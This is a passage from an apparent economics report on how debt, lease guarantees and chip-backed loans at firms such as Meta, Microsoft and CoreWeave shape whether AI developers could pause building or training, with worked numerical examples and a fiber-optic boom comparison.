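The two sides can also renegotiate. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) contrasts debt with built capacity because a lender and a borrower can cancel a contract whenever both would gain. In the first example, the lenders would not gain by forgiving part of the debt unconditionally. They would have to cut it to about 21 before the owners preferred to pause, and they expect 22 if the gamble goes ahead. But they could cut the debt to 29 on condition that the developer pauses, which would give the owners 31 instead of 30 and the lenders 29 instead of 22. This works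 only if the lenders can check that the developer has paused.

*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* concludes that renegotiation can destroy debt's value as a commitment when both sides have the same information, but generally not when one side knows more. A developer knows more than its bondholders about what its next model can do, so the two sides could find it hard to agree on new terms.

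Debt does not make firms compete more aggressively in every model. In *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts*, lenders design the loan knowing that the borrower has better information, and the resulting cost of finance makes indebted firms compete less aggressively. In Brander and Lewis's *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly* (1988), the effect of debt depends on the costs of bankruptcy. If those costs are fixed, more debt leads to more output. If they grow in proportion to the shortfall in repayment, output first falls as debt rises and then increases. Povel and Raith (2004) list published models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, less aggressive, or either. Theory alone therefore cannot show that a heavily indebted developer will scale.

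### Why heavy debt can stop a firm from building

A company has assets worth 60 and owes 100. Its owners could put 20 of new money into a project that would return 25. The company would then have 85, all of which would go to its lenders. The owners would lose 20 and the lenders would gain 25, so the owners refuse, even though the project is worth more than it costs. Economists call this "debt overhang". Myers (1976) gave the classic account in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, a working paper that became a 1977 article.

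The effect begins before a company is insolvent. Suppose its existing assets will be worth either 60 or 140, and a project costs 20 and returns 25. The owners will keep the 25 only if the assets are worth 140, because otherwise it will go to lenders. They will therefore invest only if they think the chance of the assets being worth 140 is above 80%.

Myers also showed that a company cannot always borrow more by offering to pay more. Suppose its only asset is the chance to build a data center next year for 20, and the finished building is equally likely to be worth 25, 40 or 50. The owners will build only if the building's value covers both its cost and their debt. If they owe lenders 20, they will build in the two better cases, and the lenders will receive 13.3 on average. If they owe 30, they will build only in the best case, and the lenders will receive 10 on average. No one would lend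 more than 13.3 against this project, whatever interest rate the company offered. A developer at this limit would have to stop building.

Myers found a flaw in each way around the problem. A contract requiring the company to take every worthwhile project would be unenforceable, because managers make the estimates and could always call a project worthless. Debt that falls due before the company decides whether to invest does not distort the decision, but the company then has to keep finding new loans. The lenders could also cut the debt from 100 to 62 on condition that the owners invest. The owners would then end up with 23 for their 20, and the lenders would get 62 instead of 60. But the lenders would need a reliable estimate of the project's value, which is expensive to get.

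A borrower can also accept covenants in advance, such as a limit on dividends, which keeps cash in the company. Myers compared this to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But a company that cannot pay out its cash may spend it on bad projects.

A special-purpose vehicle avoids some of the overhang. If the project that returns 25 belongs to a separate company, a new lender can advance the 20, take 22 back and leave 3 for the owners, because the old lenders have no claim on the project ahead of the new one. AI firms have other reasons to use vehicles, such as keeping debt off their own balance sheets, but either way much of the heaviest borrowing is done by separate companies rather than by the firms that train models. The vehicle behind Meta's Hyperion campus, for example, does not decide whether Meta trains another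 model. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that it borrowed about 90% of the project's value, while Meta's own debt was 25% of its capital at book value.

Risk can reverse the effect of debt overhang on investment, as Myers recognized. Suppose the company with assets of 60 and debts of 100 holds 20 of those assets in cash. It could spend the cash on a project with a 10% chance of returning 100 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The project loses 10 on average. But if it succeeds, the company will have 140 and the owners will keep 40, so the average value of their stake rises from nothing to 4. The owners would therefore spend the company's cash on this project, even though they refused to put their own money into a safe, profitable one.

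### Debt as a limit on managers

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers are tempted to expand their companies even when the returns are poor, because growth brings them power and often higher pay. The temptation is strongest in companies with free cash flow, meaning cash left over after they have funded every worthwhile project.

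Suppose a company generates 100 a year and has worthwhile projects costing 60. Its managers may spend the other 40 anyway. If the company borrows a large sum, pays it out to shareholders and then owes lenders 40 a year, the managers no longer have that 40 to spend. Promising a higher dividend would bind them less, because they could cut it later, whereas lenders can sue a company that misses its payments.

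Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold from 1973 to the late 1970s, and oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration even after the returns had fallen too low to justify it. Estimates of the value of what they found from 1982 to 1984 range from less than 60 cents to 90 cents per dollar spent. Takeovers, and the threat of them, then led several companies to borrow heavily, return cash to shareholders and cut exploration.

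AI firms mostly borrow to build, so managers control the proceeds and a new loan at first increases what they can spend. Interest and repayments limit their spending later. Jensen thought debt was a weaker restraint on fast-growing companies with profitable projects and no spare cash. These companies must repeatedly raise money from investors, who can judge their plans each time. The biggest AI spenders are moving towards that position, since their investment now uses nearly all the cash from their operations. The sharp fall in AI debt issuance between June and September 2026 may reflect this scrutiny, though companies may simply have chosen to borrow earlier in the year.

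Lenders have the most power when old debt falls due and the borrower cannot repay it from cash, because they can then refuse to refinance it unless the borrower changes its plans. They would want a pause in the first example, but not in every case. If customers would leave a developer that paused, so that it would be worth only 20, lenders owed 50 would get 20 from a pause and 22 on average from scaling, and would want the developer to keep scaling. Whether lenders want a pause depends on how much the developer's existing models would earn during it.

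### How indebted firms have competed

The best evidence on the effects of debt comes from companies that increased their debts sharply without building anything. In a leveraged buyout, investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money, which the company then has to repay. Its shops or factories stay the same, so a change in how it competes is more likely to come from the debt.

In *Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition*, Chevalier (1995) studied buyouts of American supermarket chains in the late 1980s. She found that when a chain announced a buyout, the market value of its local rivals rose. Chains were also more likely to open or expand stores in cities where a large share of the existing chains had gone through buyouts. Both results suggest that competitors expected the indebted chains to compete less aggressively, which is the opposite of what Brander and Lewis predicted. One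 explanation is that winning customers costs money now and pays off later, when an indebted chain may no longer be in business.

Phillips (1995), in *Increased Debt and Industry Product Markets*, examined prices and quantities in four industries whose firms had sharply increased their debt. In three of them, output was lower when the industry's average debt was higher. In the fourth, where the indebted firms faced rivals with little debt, output was higher when debt was higher. AI may be more like the fourth industry, since several of the biggest spenders could outspend an indebted competitor that held back, but one industry is weak evidence.

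*Capital Structure and Product Market Behavior* (1995), a US Census Bureau working paper that tracked individual plants, found that firms in industries with few competitors were more likely to close plants and less likely to invest after taking on large debts. This fits both Myers and Jensen. But a companion paper, *Capital Structure And Product Market Rivalry* (1995), found that the firms that took on these debts tended to have less productive plants, so some of them might have closed plants anyway.

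Most of this evidence suggests that debt makes firms cut back. But the studies mainly covered established industries, and much of the borrowed money went to shareholders. An AI firm that borrows to buy chips also has the chips, which give it a reason to keep producing. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether an indebted firm will build more capacity than about whether it will shut down the capacity it has.

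### The fiber-optic boom

The closest precedent for borrowing to build computing infrastructure is the rush to lay fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that American investment in telecommunications and fiber averaged about 0.8% of GDP between 1996 and 2003. He projects AI investment of about 2.8% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032 if companies build everything they have announced or planned.

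Much of the money for long-distance networks came from bonds and bank loans, and lenders were counting on traffic that did not yet exist. Industry executives repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Several companies laid cable along the same routes, and many of their expected customers then disappeared. Ramzanali (2026) reports in *After the AI Crash* that 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies launched in this period and that 4,800 of them no longer existed by mid-2003.

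Global Crossing, which had built an international network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. Williams Communications followed in April. In July, WorldCom filed with about $41 billion of debt, after revealing that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history at the time.

Their networks kept carrying traffic, because US law lets a bankrupt company operate while a court decides what its creditors will receive. WorldCom left bankruptcy in 2004 as MCI, without most of its debt, and Verizon bought it in 2006. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for a majority of Global Crossing in 2003. Level 3, a network company that had also borrowed heavily but avoided bankruptcy, bought Williams's old network in 2005 and Global Crossing in 2011.

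Default removed the owners and left the cable, but most of the fiber in the new cables was still dark when the companies failed, meaning that nobody had connected the equipment needed to send signals through it. It became useful over the following years as traffic grew. Meanwhile, companies laid little new long-distance cable. In this report's terms, the bust paused building but left the existing network running.

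Finished capacity can keep running after its owner defaults because, as the last section showed, it is worth running at any price above its running cost, whatever the owner paid for it. The default changes who receives the income, and the only debts that matter to the new owner are its own.

Default can also make building easier. If a court cancels the debts of the company in Myers's example, its owners will invest 20 to earn 25. But the fiber companies did not start building again when they left bankruptcy, because there was already far too much cable. An AI firm that went bankrupt while computing capacity was scarce might soon start expanding again under a new owner.

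### Why chips would leave less behind

Fiber can work for decades, and engineers can make it carry far more traffic by replacing the equipment at each end. Chips lose value much faster. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, assumes that owners write off the cost of AI chips evenly over four years. On that schedule, new chips would lose nearly half their book value in the nearly two years that Global Crossing spent in bankruptcy.

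A chip can keep working after its owner has written it off. Owners usually replace it because a newer chip would make better use of the same electricity, which is in short supply at many sites. Suppose a unit of computing sells for 12. An old chip costs 5 per unit to run. A new chip costs 8 per unit, including its purchase price, and does 2.2 times as much computing with the same power. With the power that lets the old chip earn 7 above its running costs, the new chip earns 8.8 after all its costs, so the owner replaces a chip that is still profitable. If the price falls to 10, the old chip earns 5 and the new one 4.4, so the owner keeps the old chip.

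Matsuoka applies this reasoning to Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and estimates that it covers its running costs at about $0.054 per petabyte of data moved through its memory. If memory became cheaper again, owners would start replacing it with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips once the market price exceeded about $0.11. If the memory shortage continued, they would keep their old chips longer. His figures come from a scenario analysis with many assumptions, but they show that how long a chip stays in use depends on prices as well as on its age.

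Older chips also suit some kinds of work better than others. Matsuoka estimates that just holding a large model such as GLM-5.2 in memory takes about ten H100s, or three of Nvidia's newer GB300s. After a default, old chips could keep serving smaller models cheaply while becoming less useful for the largest ones.

The buildings and power connections would last longer, but they account for only about a third of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus. Someone who got such a site for free after the chips had aged would still have to spend billions to fill it again. The building might also need work, because racks of AI chips now draw 80 to 120 kilowatts or more, compared with 5 to 10 for racks of ordinary servers in the past, and air cooling cannot handle that much. Still, a site with a large power connection would be attractive, because getting a new one can take years.

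Ramzanali expects an AI bust to halt data center construction, especially at sites the hyperscalers do not own, and to bankrupt some of the smaller companies that rent out chips. He proposes that Congress turn stranded data centers into a public cloud, which would need new chips within a few years. If Congress did not do this, surviving developers could rent or buy the chips in those data centers cheaply. A bust could therefore slow the growth of computing capacity while making it cheaper, for a time, to train a new model.

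### Telling the two effects apart

Gambling moves value from lenders to owners, while investing under a debt overhang moves it from owners to lenders. One way to test which is happening is to look at a company's share and bond prices when it announces more spending on capacity, since they should react differently in each case.

| What investors think of the new spending | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
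| It is worthwhile, and both sides gain | Rise | Rise |
| It is a gamble at the lenders' expense | Rise | Fall |
| It mainly makes the lenders safer | Fall | Rise |
| It is a waste of money | Fall | Fall |

Four big spenders lost value after their October 2026 results, which fits either of the last two rows. The last is more likely because these companies have so little debt relative to their value. The market's reaction to a developer announcing a pause would be more revealing. If the developer's bonds rose and its shares fell, that would suggest its debt gave the owners a reason to scale that its lenders did not share. The test works best for companies with traded shares and bonds, and other news on the same day can make the result harder to interpret.

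Who provides the money also matters. If owners put new money into expansion, debt overhang is not holding them back much. A company that spends its remaining cash on ever larger and riskier projects as its credit worsens looks more like it is gambling. If a company stops building because nobody will lend to it, the cause may be overhang, or lenders may think the project is bad. If the same lenders would finance the project in a separate vehicle, the company's old debts are the problem.

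Finally, the firm with the debt has to be the one that decides whether to scale. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips that it buys largely with loans, could come close to default without any of its customers wanting to gamble. The same is true of Oracle, whose borrowing pays for data centers that other companies use. Their debts affect how much they can build, but only indirectly affect a developer's training plans.

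A developer can face the same temptation without borrowing. The first example works the same way if the 50 is owed under a take-or-pay contract instead of a loan. A developer that could pay whatever happened would still pause, because it would owe the same amount whether it paused or scaled. If it could pay only when its next model succeeded, its owners would prefer to scale, and the company that rented it the capacity would bear most of the loss if the model failed.

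## Meta and Microsoft: large firms that keep a way out

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and it can pay its data center bills whether or not its next model succeeds. Its owners therefore have little reason to gamble with lenders' money in the way the last section described. But the cost of getting out of its contracts might hold such a company to its plans. For one large project, Meta has published enough of the terms to estimate that cost.

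### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta is building Hyperion, a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta moved it into a special-purpose vehicle, a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%, and they agreed to split the development costs of about $27 billion in the same proportions. That sum covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

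Meta contributed the land and the half-built structures. According to Meta (2025), the Blue Owl funds then put in about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Some of the money Meta had already spent on the site was therefore not sunk.

Blue Owl raised part of its share by selling bonds to PIMCO, a large bond manager, and to a few other investors. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) puts the debt at $26 billion. Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, reasoning that the decisions that most affect the venture's finances are about finding new tenants and selling buildings, and that it does not control them.

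Meta will rent the whole campus. The leases begin in 2029 and run for four years at a total rent of about $12.3 billion, and Meta can renew them for up to 20 years in all. Lenders would not normally put $26 billion into a site whose only tenant could leave after four years, so Meta gave a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or declines to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the property's value at that time and an agreed threshold. The thresholds, which cap what Meta can owe, total about $28 billion at first and decline over time. Bloomberg reported that the guarantee "made all the difference" in getting lenders to bid for the deal.

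Each property has its own lease and its own threshold, so Meta could in principle give up some buildings and keep others.

Meta has since used the same design for a campus in El Paso, Texas, with the asset manager BlackRock owning 80%. According to Meta, the leases last four years with four options to extend, and its guarantee is about $13 billion, compared with $12.5 billion of debt. In both ventures the guarantee starts out slightly larger than the debt, so it mainly protects the bondholders.

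### The price of leaving in 2033

Hyperion's first leases run out in 2033. Suppose Meta no longer needs the campus by then and the thresholds still total $28 billion. This overstates the cost, because the thresholds will have declined. If other companies are still short of computing capacity, the site might be worth $20 billion, and Meta would owe the $8 billion difference. If they have stopped expanding too, it might be worth only $10 billion, and Meta would owe $18 billion.

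Meta can afford either payment. Meta (2026) reported operating cash flow of $32.79 billion for the third quarter of 2026, and the total for the four quarters to September was $133.1 billion. The smaller payment equals about three weeks of that cash flow and the larger about seven weeks.

Whether Meta would choose to pay the guarantee depends on the alternative, which is to renew for at least 12 more years and outlast it. At the initial rent, that would cost $36.9 billion, or about $26 billion in 2033 value if Meta discounts later payments at 6% a year. Leaving running costs aside, Meta would renew without a guarantee only if the campus were worth at least that much to it. The guarantee lowers that threshold by the payment Meta would avoid by staying.

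| Resale value of the campus in 2033 | Payment for leaving | Share of a year's operating cash flow | Least the campus must be worth to Meta over 12 years for renewal to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | None | None | $26 billion |
| $20 billion | $8 billion | 6% | $18 billion |
| $10 billion | $18 billion | 14% | $8 billion |

The guarantee therefore gives Meta an incentive to keep the campus, and that incentive grows as the campus loses value. But if the campus were useless to Meta, leaving would be cheaper than staying in both cases. Meta could also renew for one term and decide again in 2037, when it would know more about demand.

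Meta's 20% stake, in which it will have invested roughly $5.7 billion by the time the campus is finished, would also lose value. Meta estimates that it could lose at most about $46 billion on the venture, counting the stake, the first four years' rent and the whole guarantee. That is about four months of its operating cash flow.

None of these terms penalizes a training pause. If Meta stopped training its largest models in 2027, it would still owe the same rent from 2029 to 2033, and it could use the campus to run existing models or its advertising systems. Meta's finance chief said in October 2026 that the company's capacity gives it "the flexibility to allocate resources across model training, core business growth" and new products.

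A long, industry-wide pause in building would make it more expensive for a company to leave a site, because few others would want it. In the pause game described earlier, the penalty for pausing was the same whatever the rival did. Here it depends on what rivals do, because a company can expect a good resale price if it gives up capacity alone, but not if they all do so together.

### Contracts that offer no exit price

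Hyperion is only part of what Meta has committed to. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's AI commitments at $454.52 billion, more than three years of operating cash flow. At the end of March, Meta had $237.67 billion of non-cancelable contracts, mostly for cloud capacity, servers, network equipment and data centers. It had also signed $182.88 billion of leases that had not yet begun, with terms of up to 30 years.

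Like take-or-pay contracts, these commitments reduce what Meta would save by pausing but don't add to the cost of pausing. They would weaken the case for a pause in building more than the Hyperion guarantee does.

Meta's non-cancelable commitments do not fix all of its future spending. As of the end of March, $47.65 billion of them were due in 2027, about a third of what Meta expects to spend on capital in 2026. Meta signed another $24 billion of multi-year contracts in April and has presumably signed more since. In October it was still working out its 2027 budget.

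Under one cloud contract, Meta may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of capacity over five years, but that amount falls if the provider can sell the capacity to other customers. As with the guarantee, what Meta owes depends on other companies' demand for the capacity it gives up.

### Microsoft's cancelled leases

In February 2025, analysts at the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had cancelled US leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" of data center capacity with at least two private operators. They based this on inquiries with suppliers. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had also stopped turning statements of qualifications, the agreements that precede a lease, into leases. The analysts could not confirm whether that was only a delay, according to Data Center Dynamics.

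The cancelled leases were small for Microsoft. By Van Nieuwerburgh's estimates, the buildings and power equipment for a 200-megawatt campus would cost somewhat under $3 billion, while Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year. The unsigned leases may have mattered more, because Microsoft could drop them before they became binding.

Microsoft attributed some of the cancellations to late buildings or power connections, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is canceling data center leases, analysts say*. If a lease lets the tenant leave when the landlord misses a deadline, a delay makes a binding lease optional. TD Cowen suggested that Microsoft was using the delays as a justification, and compared this with Meta's behavior in 2022, when Meta cancelled several leases connected with its virtual-reality plans. No termination payment by Microsoft has become public,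 but such leases are private and a settlement could easily stay private too.

The landlords may not have lost much. In March 2025, TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had pulled back from more leases in the US and Europe, and that other companies had stepped in. Google took over capacity abroad and Meta did so in the US, according to Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*. A landlord has little reason to fight over a cancelled lease when another tenant is waiting. The episode is good evidence that one large company can withdraw cheaply while its rivals are expanding, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if Microsoft, Google and Meta all withdrew at once.

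Microsoft said at the time that it might "strategically pace or adjust our infrastructure in some areas" while continuing to grow everywhere. By the autumn of 2026 it was relying on outside capacity again. It spent about $45.2 billion on capital in the third quarter, against a plan of about $50 billion. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) attributes the shortfall to late delivery of some third-party capacity, not to a decision by Microsoft to invest less. Fitzgerald likewise attributes a $5 billion cut in Microsoft's full-year forecast to those late deliveries.

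Late delivery thus helped Microsoft get out of leases in 2025 and held back its plans in 2026. A company that gives up leases may later have to wait for new ones, a drawback that doesn't appear in any contract. The wait is longer when demand is high, which is also when landlords are most willing to let a tenant go.

### Spending too much or building too little

On the *Access* podcast in September 2025, Meta's CEO, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was "quite possible" that AI was a bubble. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be "very unfortunate, obviously", but "I actually think the risk is higher on the other side." He meant the risk of building too slowly and missing out on superintelligence, or AI smarter than humans. Meta had said it would spend at least $600 billion in the US by 2028 on data centers and other operations.

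Zuckerberg said in this remark that he could accept losing about 18 months of Meta's present operating cash flow, which is more than ten times the larger payment for leaving Hyperion. He did not say that Meta had to continue because of what it had already spent. If he meant it, he is not trapped by sunk costs, although people often cite the remark as proof that Meta cannot stop. He continues because he fears being late, which is the rivalry motive from the first section.

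This was a remark in an interview, of course, and he might feel differently if Meta actually had to write off $200 billion.

### When the cash runs short

Exit payments matter more now that the largest firms no longer have surplus cash. The table gives figures for the third quarter of 2026 in billions of dollars, though the companies define some of its terms differently.

| | Capital spending | Free cash flow | Planned capital spending for 2026 |
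|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |

It was Meta's first quarter of negative free cash flow since it listed its shares in 2012, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Its free cash flow had been $12.39 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $784 million in the second. Alphabet's shortfall was partly due to a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the chips it was stockpiling to sell. Microsoft's surplus would have been smaller if its capacity had arrived on time.

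Oracle's spending makes the total worse. Over the first nine months of 2026, these four firms and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital, more than the $542.9 billion they generated from operations, according to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). Capital spending had not exceeded operating cash flow before in a series that starts in 2011.

The five firms cut share buybacks first, by 83% to $13.6 billion. Alphabet and Meta, which had bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025, bought none. Buybacks are the easiest spending to stop because companies have no obligation to make them. With most buybacks gone, the firms have to cover the next shortfall with savings, new money from investors or cuts to their building plans.

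Microsoft can borrow easily. In late October it sold $25 billion of bonds and received about $115 billion in orders, according to Globes' *הנתון שמסביר מה מבהיל כל כך את וול סטריט* (2026). Meta's position is weaker. S&P, a credit-rating agency, kept Meta's rating at AA−, which is still high, but changed the outlook to negative. Meta disputes the assessment.

Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion by selling shares: $25 billion from ordinary shares, $12.5 billion from preferred shares paying 6.5% a year and up to $60 billion from later share sales. The later sales would use non-voting shares, so Zuckerberg would keep control. EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026) reports that Meta may need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years.

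Ordinary shares commit a company less than debt does, because shareholders cannot demand repayment if Meta pauses. The preferred shares, however, would cost Meta about $0.8 billion a year in dividends even if it paused. Investors who buy shares to fund growth will also expect growth, and two of them, Nvidia and AMD, have a direct interest in it because they sell AI chips. Nvidia plans to invest $3 billion in the offering and AMD $1 billion.

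Pausing construction would ease Meta's cash shortage. S&P expects Meta's capital spending to exceed its cash from operations by $71 billion in 2027, nearly four times the larger payment for leaving Hyperion.

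## CoreWeave: loans secured on chips and customer contracts

Meta can cover losses on data centers with money from advertising, but CoreWeave has no other business. It started in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner, bought large numbers of graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models), and now rents them to companies such as Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has never made a profit, and it owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). Other published totals range from about $43 billion to $51 billion, and the highest includes obligations other than debt.

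About $17.6 billion of this is in seven loans that CoreWeave took out to serve particular customers. The lenders collect from those customers' payments before CoreWeave does, and some can demand faster repayment if a customer's contract shrinks. If financing terms stop any AI company from slowing down, CoreWeave should be one of them.

### How a deal loan works

CoreWeave calls these "delayed draw term loans" because the lenders promise a sum at the start and CoreWeave draws on it as it buys equipment.

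1. One or more customers sign contracts to rent computing capacity, usually for several years.
2. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary as a special-purpose vehicle for the deal. In CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), for example, the borrower is a company called CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV.
3. The subsidiary borrows part of the price of the chips and buys them from CoreWeave, which pays for the rest.
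4. The customers' payments go into the subsidiary's own bank account, and the lenders collect what they are due from that account first.
5. CoreWeave receives what is left.

*CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the seven loan agreements that CoreWeave numbers from 1.0 to 5.5 and combines them with the company's quarterly report for September.

| Loan | Signed | Owed on June 30, 2026 ($ million) | Owed on September 30, 2026 ($ million) | Repayments | CoreWeave guarantees it |
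|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2023 | 1,300 | 1,139 | Quarterly, on a fixed schedule | Yes |
| 2.0 | May 2024 | 3,190 | 2,796 | Quarterly, by a coverage test | Yes |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | 3,000 | 2,494 | Quarterly, by a coverage test with a minimum | Yes |
| 3.0 | July 2025 | 2,215 | 2,323 | Monthly since April 2026 | One of two borrowers |
| 4.0 | March 2026 | 2,837 | 4,583 | Monthly, starting by mid-2027 | No |
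| 5.0 | May 2026 | 1,101 | 2,749 | Monthly from November 2026 | Yes |
| 5.5 | August 2026 | 0 | 1,555 | Monthly from February 2027 | Yes |

The loans cover 60% to 90% of the equipment's cost. Loan 5.5 has a 70% limit, so the subsidiary can borrow $70 million to buy $100 million of chips, and CoreWeave must provide the other $30 million. Interest ranges from 2.25 to 13 percentage points above a benchmark rate.

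These terms depend on the customer at least as much as on CoreWeave. All three main rating agencies class CoreWeave's own debt as junk, meaning they see a substantial risk of default. But Moody's rated loan 4.0 A3, well inside the "investment grade" range that cautious lenders prefer, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility* (2026). Press reports identify the customer as Meta. The loan has the lowest interest margin, covers 90% of the equipment, and is the only one that CoreWeave does not guarantee at all. If Meta stopped paying, the lenders would have the chips and a claim on Meta's contract, but no claim on CoreWeave itself. CoreWeave has to make up a shortfall on the other loans, although its guarantee for loan 3.0 covers only one of the two borrowers.

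### When a customer cuts its contract

Suppose a customer still has 140 to pay under its contract, and the subsidiary still owes its lenders 100 in interest and principal. The contract then covers the debt 1.40 times. Under loans 2.0 and 2.1, the subsidiary must repay enough each quarter to keep this ratio at 1.40, or enough to keep the loan below a set share of the chips' depreciated cost, whichever is more.

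If the customer then cuts its contract by 30%, its payments fall to 98 and the ratio falls to 0.98. A customer with a take-or-pay contract cannot do this on its own, but CoreWeave might agree to it if CoreWeave had delivered late or the customer could not afford the full amount. At a ratio of 1.40, payments of 98 can support only 70 of debt, so the subsidiary must repay about 30 at its next payment date, ignoring the interest saved. If the subsidiary's account holds less than that, CoreWeave pays the difference under its guarantee.

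| | Before the cut | After the cut, with a fixed schedule | After the cut, with the coverage test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's remaining payments | 140 | 98 | 98 |
| Extra repayment due now | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Debt left to pay after that | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| CoreWeave's total gain or loss | 40 | −2 | −2 |

CoreWeave loses 42 in both cases, which is what the customer saves. The coverage test only changes the timing. With a fixed schedule, the contract would fall short by 2 near the end of the loan. With the test, CoreWeave has to raise up to 30 immediately and gets 28 back over the following years. A company with plenty of cash would hardly notice the difference, but one already borrowing to pay its bills might not be able to raise the money.

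The test can speed up repayment even when nobody cuts a contract. If the contracts end before the loan does, each customer payment reduces the contract revenue left to back the remaining debt, so the subsidiary has to repay faster to keep meeting the test. Cape Fear Advisors thinks this explains why repayments on loans 2.0 and 2.1 have been faster than a level schedule would require. Repayments on loan 2.0 totaled $1.85 billion in the first half of 2026.

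If neither the subsidiary nor CoreWeave made the payment, the lenders could enforce the loan or accept a smaller payment. Their agreement has sections on financial covenants, events of default, remedies and a "right to equity cure", which in loans of this kind usually lets the owner fix a missed financial ratio by putting in new money. After a default, lenders can typically refuse further draws, demand the whole loan back and seize the collateral. But chips with a paying customer are worth more than chips without one, so the lenders would often do better to accept the smaller payment. The agreement for loan 2.0 records a "limited waiver" from December 2024, so CoreWeave's lenders have shown some flexibility before.

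CoreWeave may find waivers harder to get from now on, because many lenders are harder to persuade than a few. Its first loans came from a fairly small group of private lenders that included Blackstone and Magnetar. CoreWeave describes loan 5.0 as the first of its kind that banks sold on to a broad public market.

### The clause that holds the schedule in place

A developer that wanted to slow down might ask CoreWeave to deliver later, or to spread the same payments over more years, rather than try to cut its contract. CoreWeave agreed to a similar change in November 2025, when a customer whose capacity was late moved its delivery dates and extended the contract, keeping its total value the same, as Fortune (2025) reported. CoreWeave also cut its planned capital spending for that year from at least $20 billion to no more than $14 billion.

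Loan 2.1 makes this kind of favor more expensive. Under a clause its lenders obtained in September 2025, no change to the customer contracts behind the loan can reduce its repayments below the amounts projected when they signed, unless those lenders agree. Any amendment that cuts a contract's value by 3% or more also triggers an update of the projections.

In the example, suppose the 140 was due over five years, or 28 a year, and loan payments are 20 a year. CoreWeave keeps 8 a year, or 40 in total. If the customer spreads the same 140 over eight years, it pays only 17.5 a year, so CoreWeave must add 2.5 a year to cover the loan payments. Over the five years of the loan, it puts in 12.5 before it receives anything. It then collects 52.5 over the last three years, which leaves it with the same 40 overall.

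The clause thus adds a small charge for pausing, which the customer's own contract doesn't mention. CoreWeave bears the charge, so it has a reason to refuse a customer's request to pause or to ask for payment in return for agreeing. The four newest loans follow percentage schedules fixed at signing, so they probably have a similar effect. CoreWeave left those schedules out of its filings, so a rival could not work out from the public record how much a delay would cost.

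### A customer's training pause

If a developer instead stops training its most capable models for six months and asks CoreWeave for no concessions, it still owes the same amount under a take-or-pay contract. The subsidiary receives the same cash and pays its lenders on time, and the coverage ratio does not change. The loan gives the lenders no claim against a developer for stopping training.

A longer pause could cause trouble if it cut the developer's revenue so much that the developer could not pay. Loan 3.0 is especially relevant because CoreWeave (2025) said it would pay for equipment to serve OpenAI. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports in *CoreWeave* that the loan has a "cash trap" whose terms name OpenAI. A cash trap typically keeps surplus money in the subsidiary's account after a warning sign, instead of letting it pass to the parent. CoreWeave could therefore lose the use of that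 money before OpenAI missed a payment.

Renewal is the other weak point. The contracts behind the earlier loans lasted until the loans matured, but those behind loan 5.5 last about three years on average, while the loan lasts about five, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) explains. If the full $2.6 billion were repaid in equal installments over five years, about $1 billion would still be outstanding when the average contract ended. CoreWeave would then have to renew the contracts or rent three-year-old chips to new customers. This would be easy at the moment, since rents for two older generations of Nvidia chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). It might be much harder if several developers had stopped training and were trying to rent out their own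 capacity.

Nvidia would then bear some of the loss, because it has agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. An industry-wide pause would also hurt Nvidia's chip sales, so Nvidia would be weaker just when CoreWeave needed its support.

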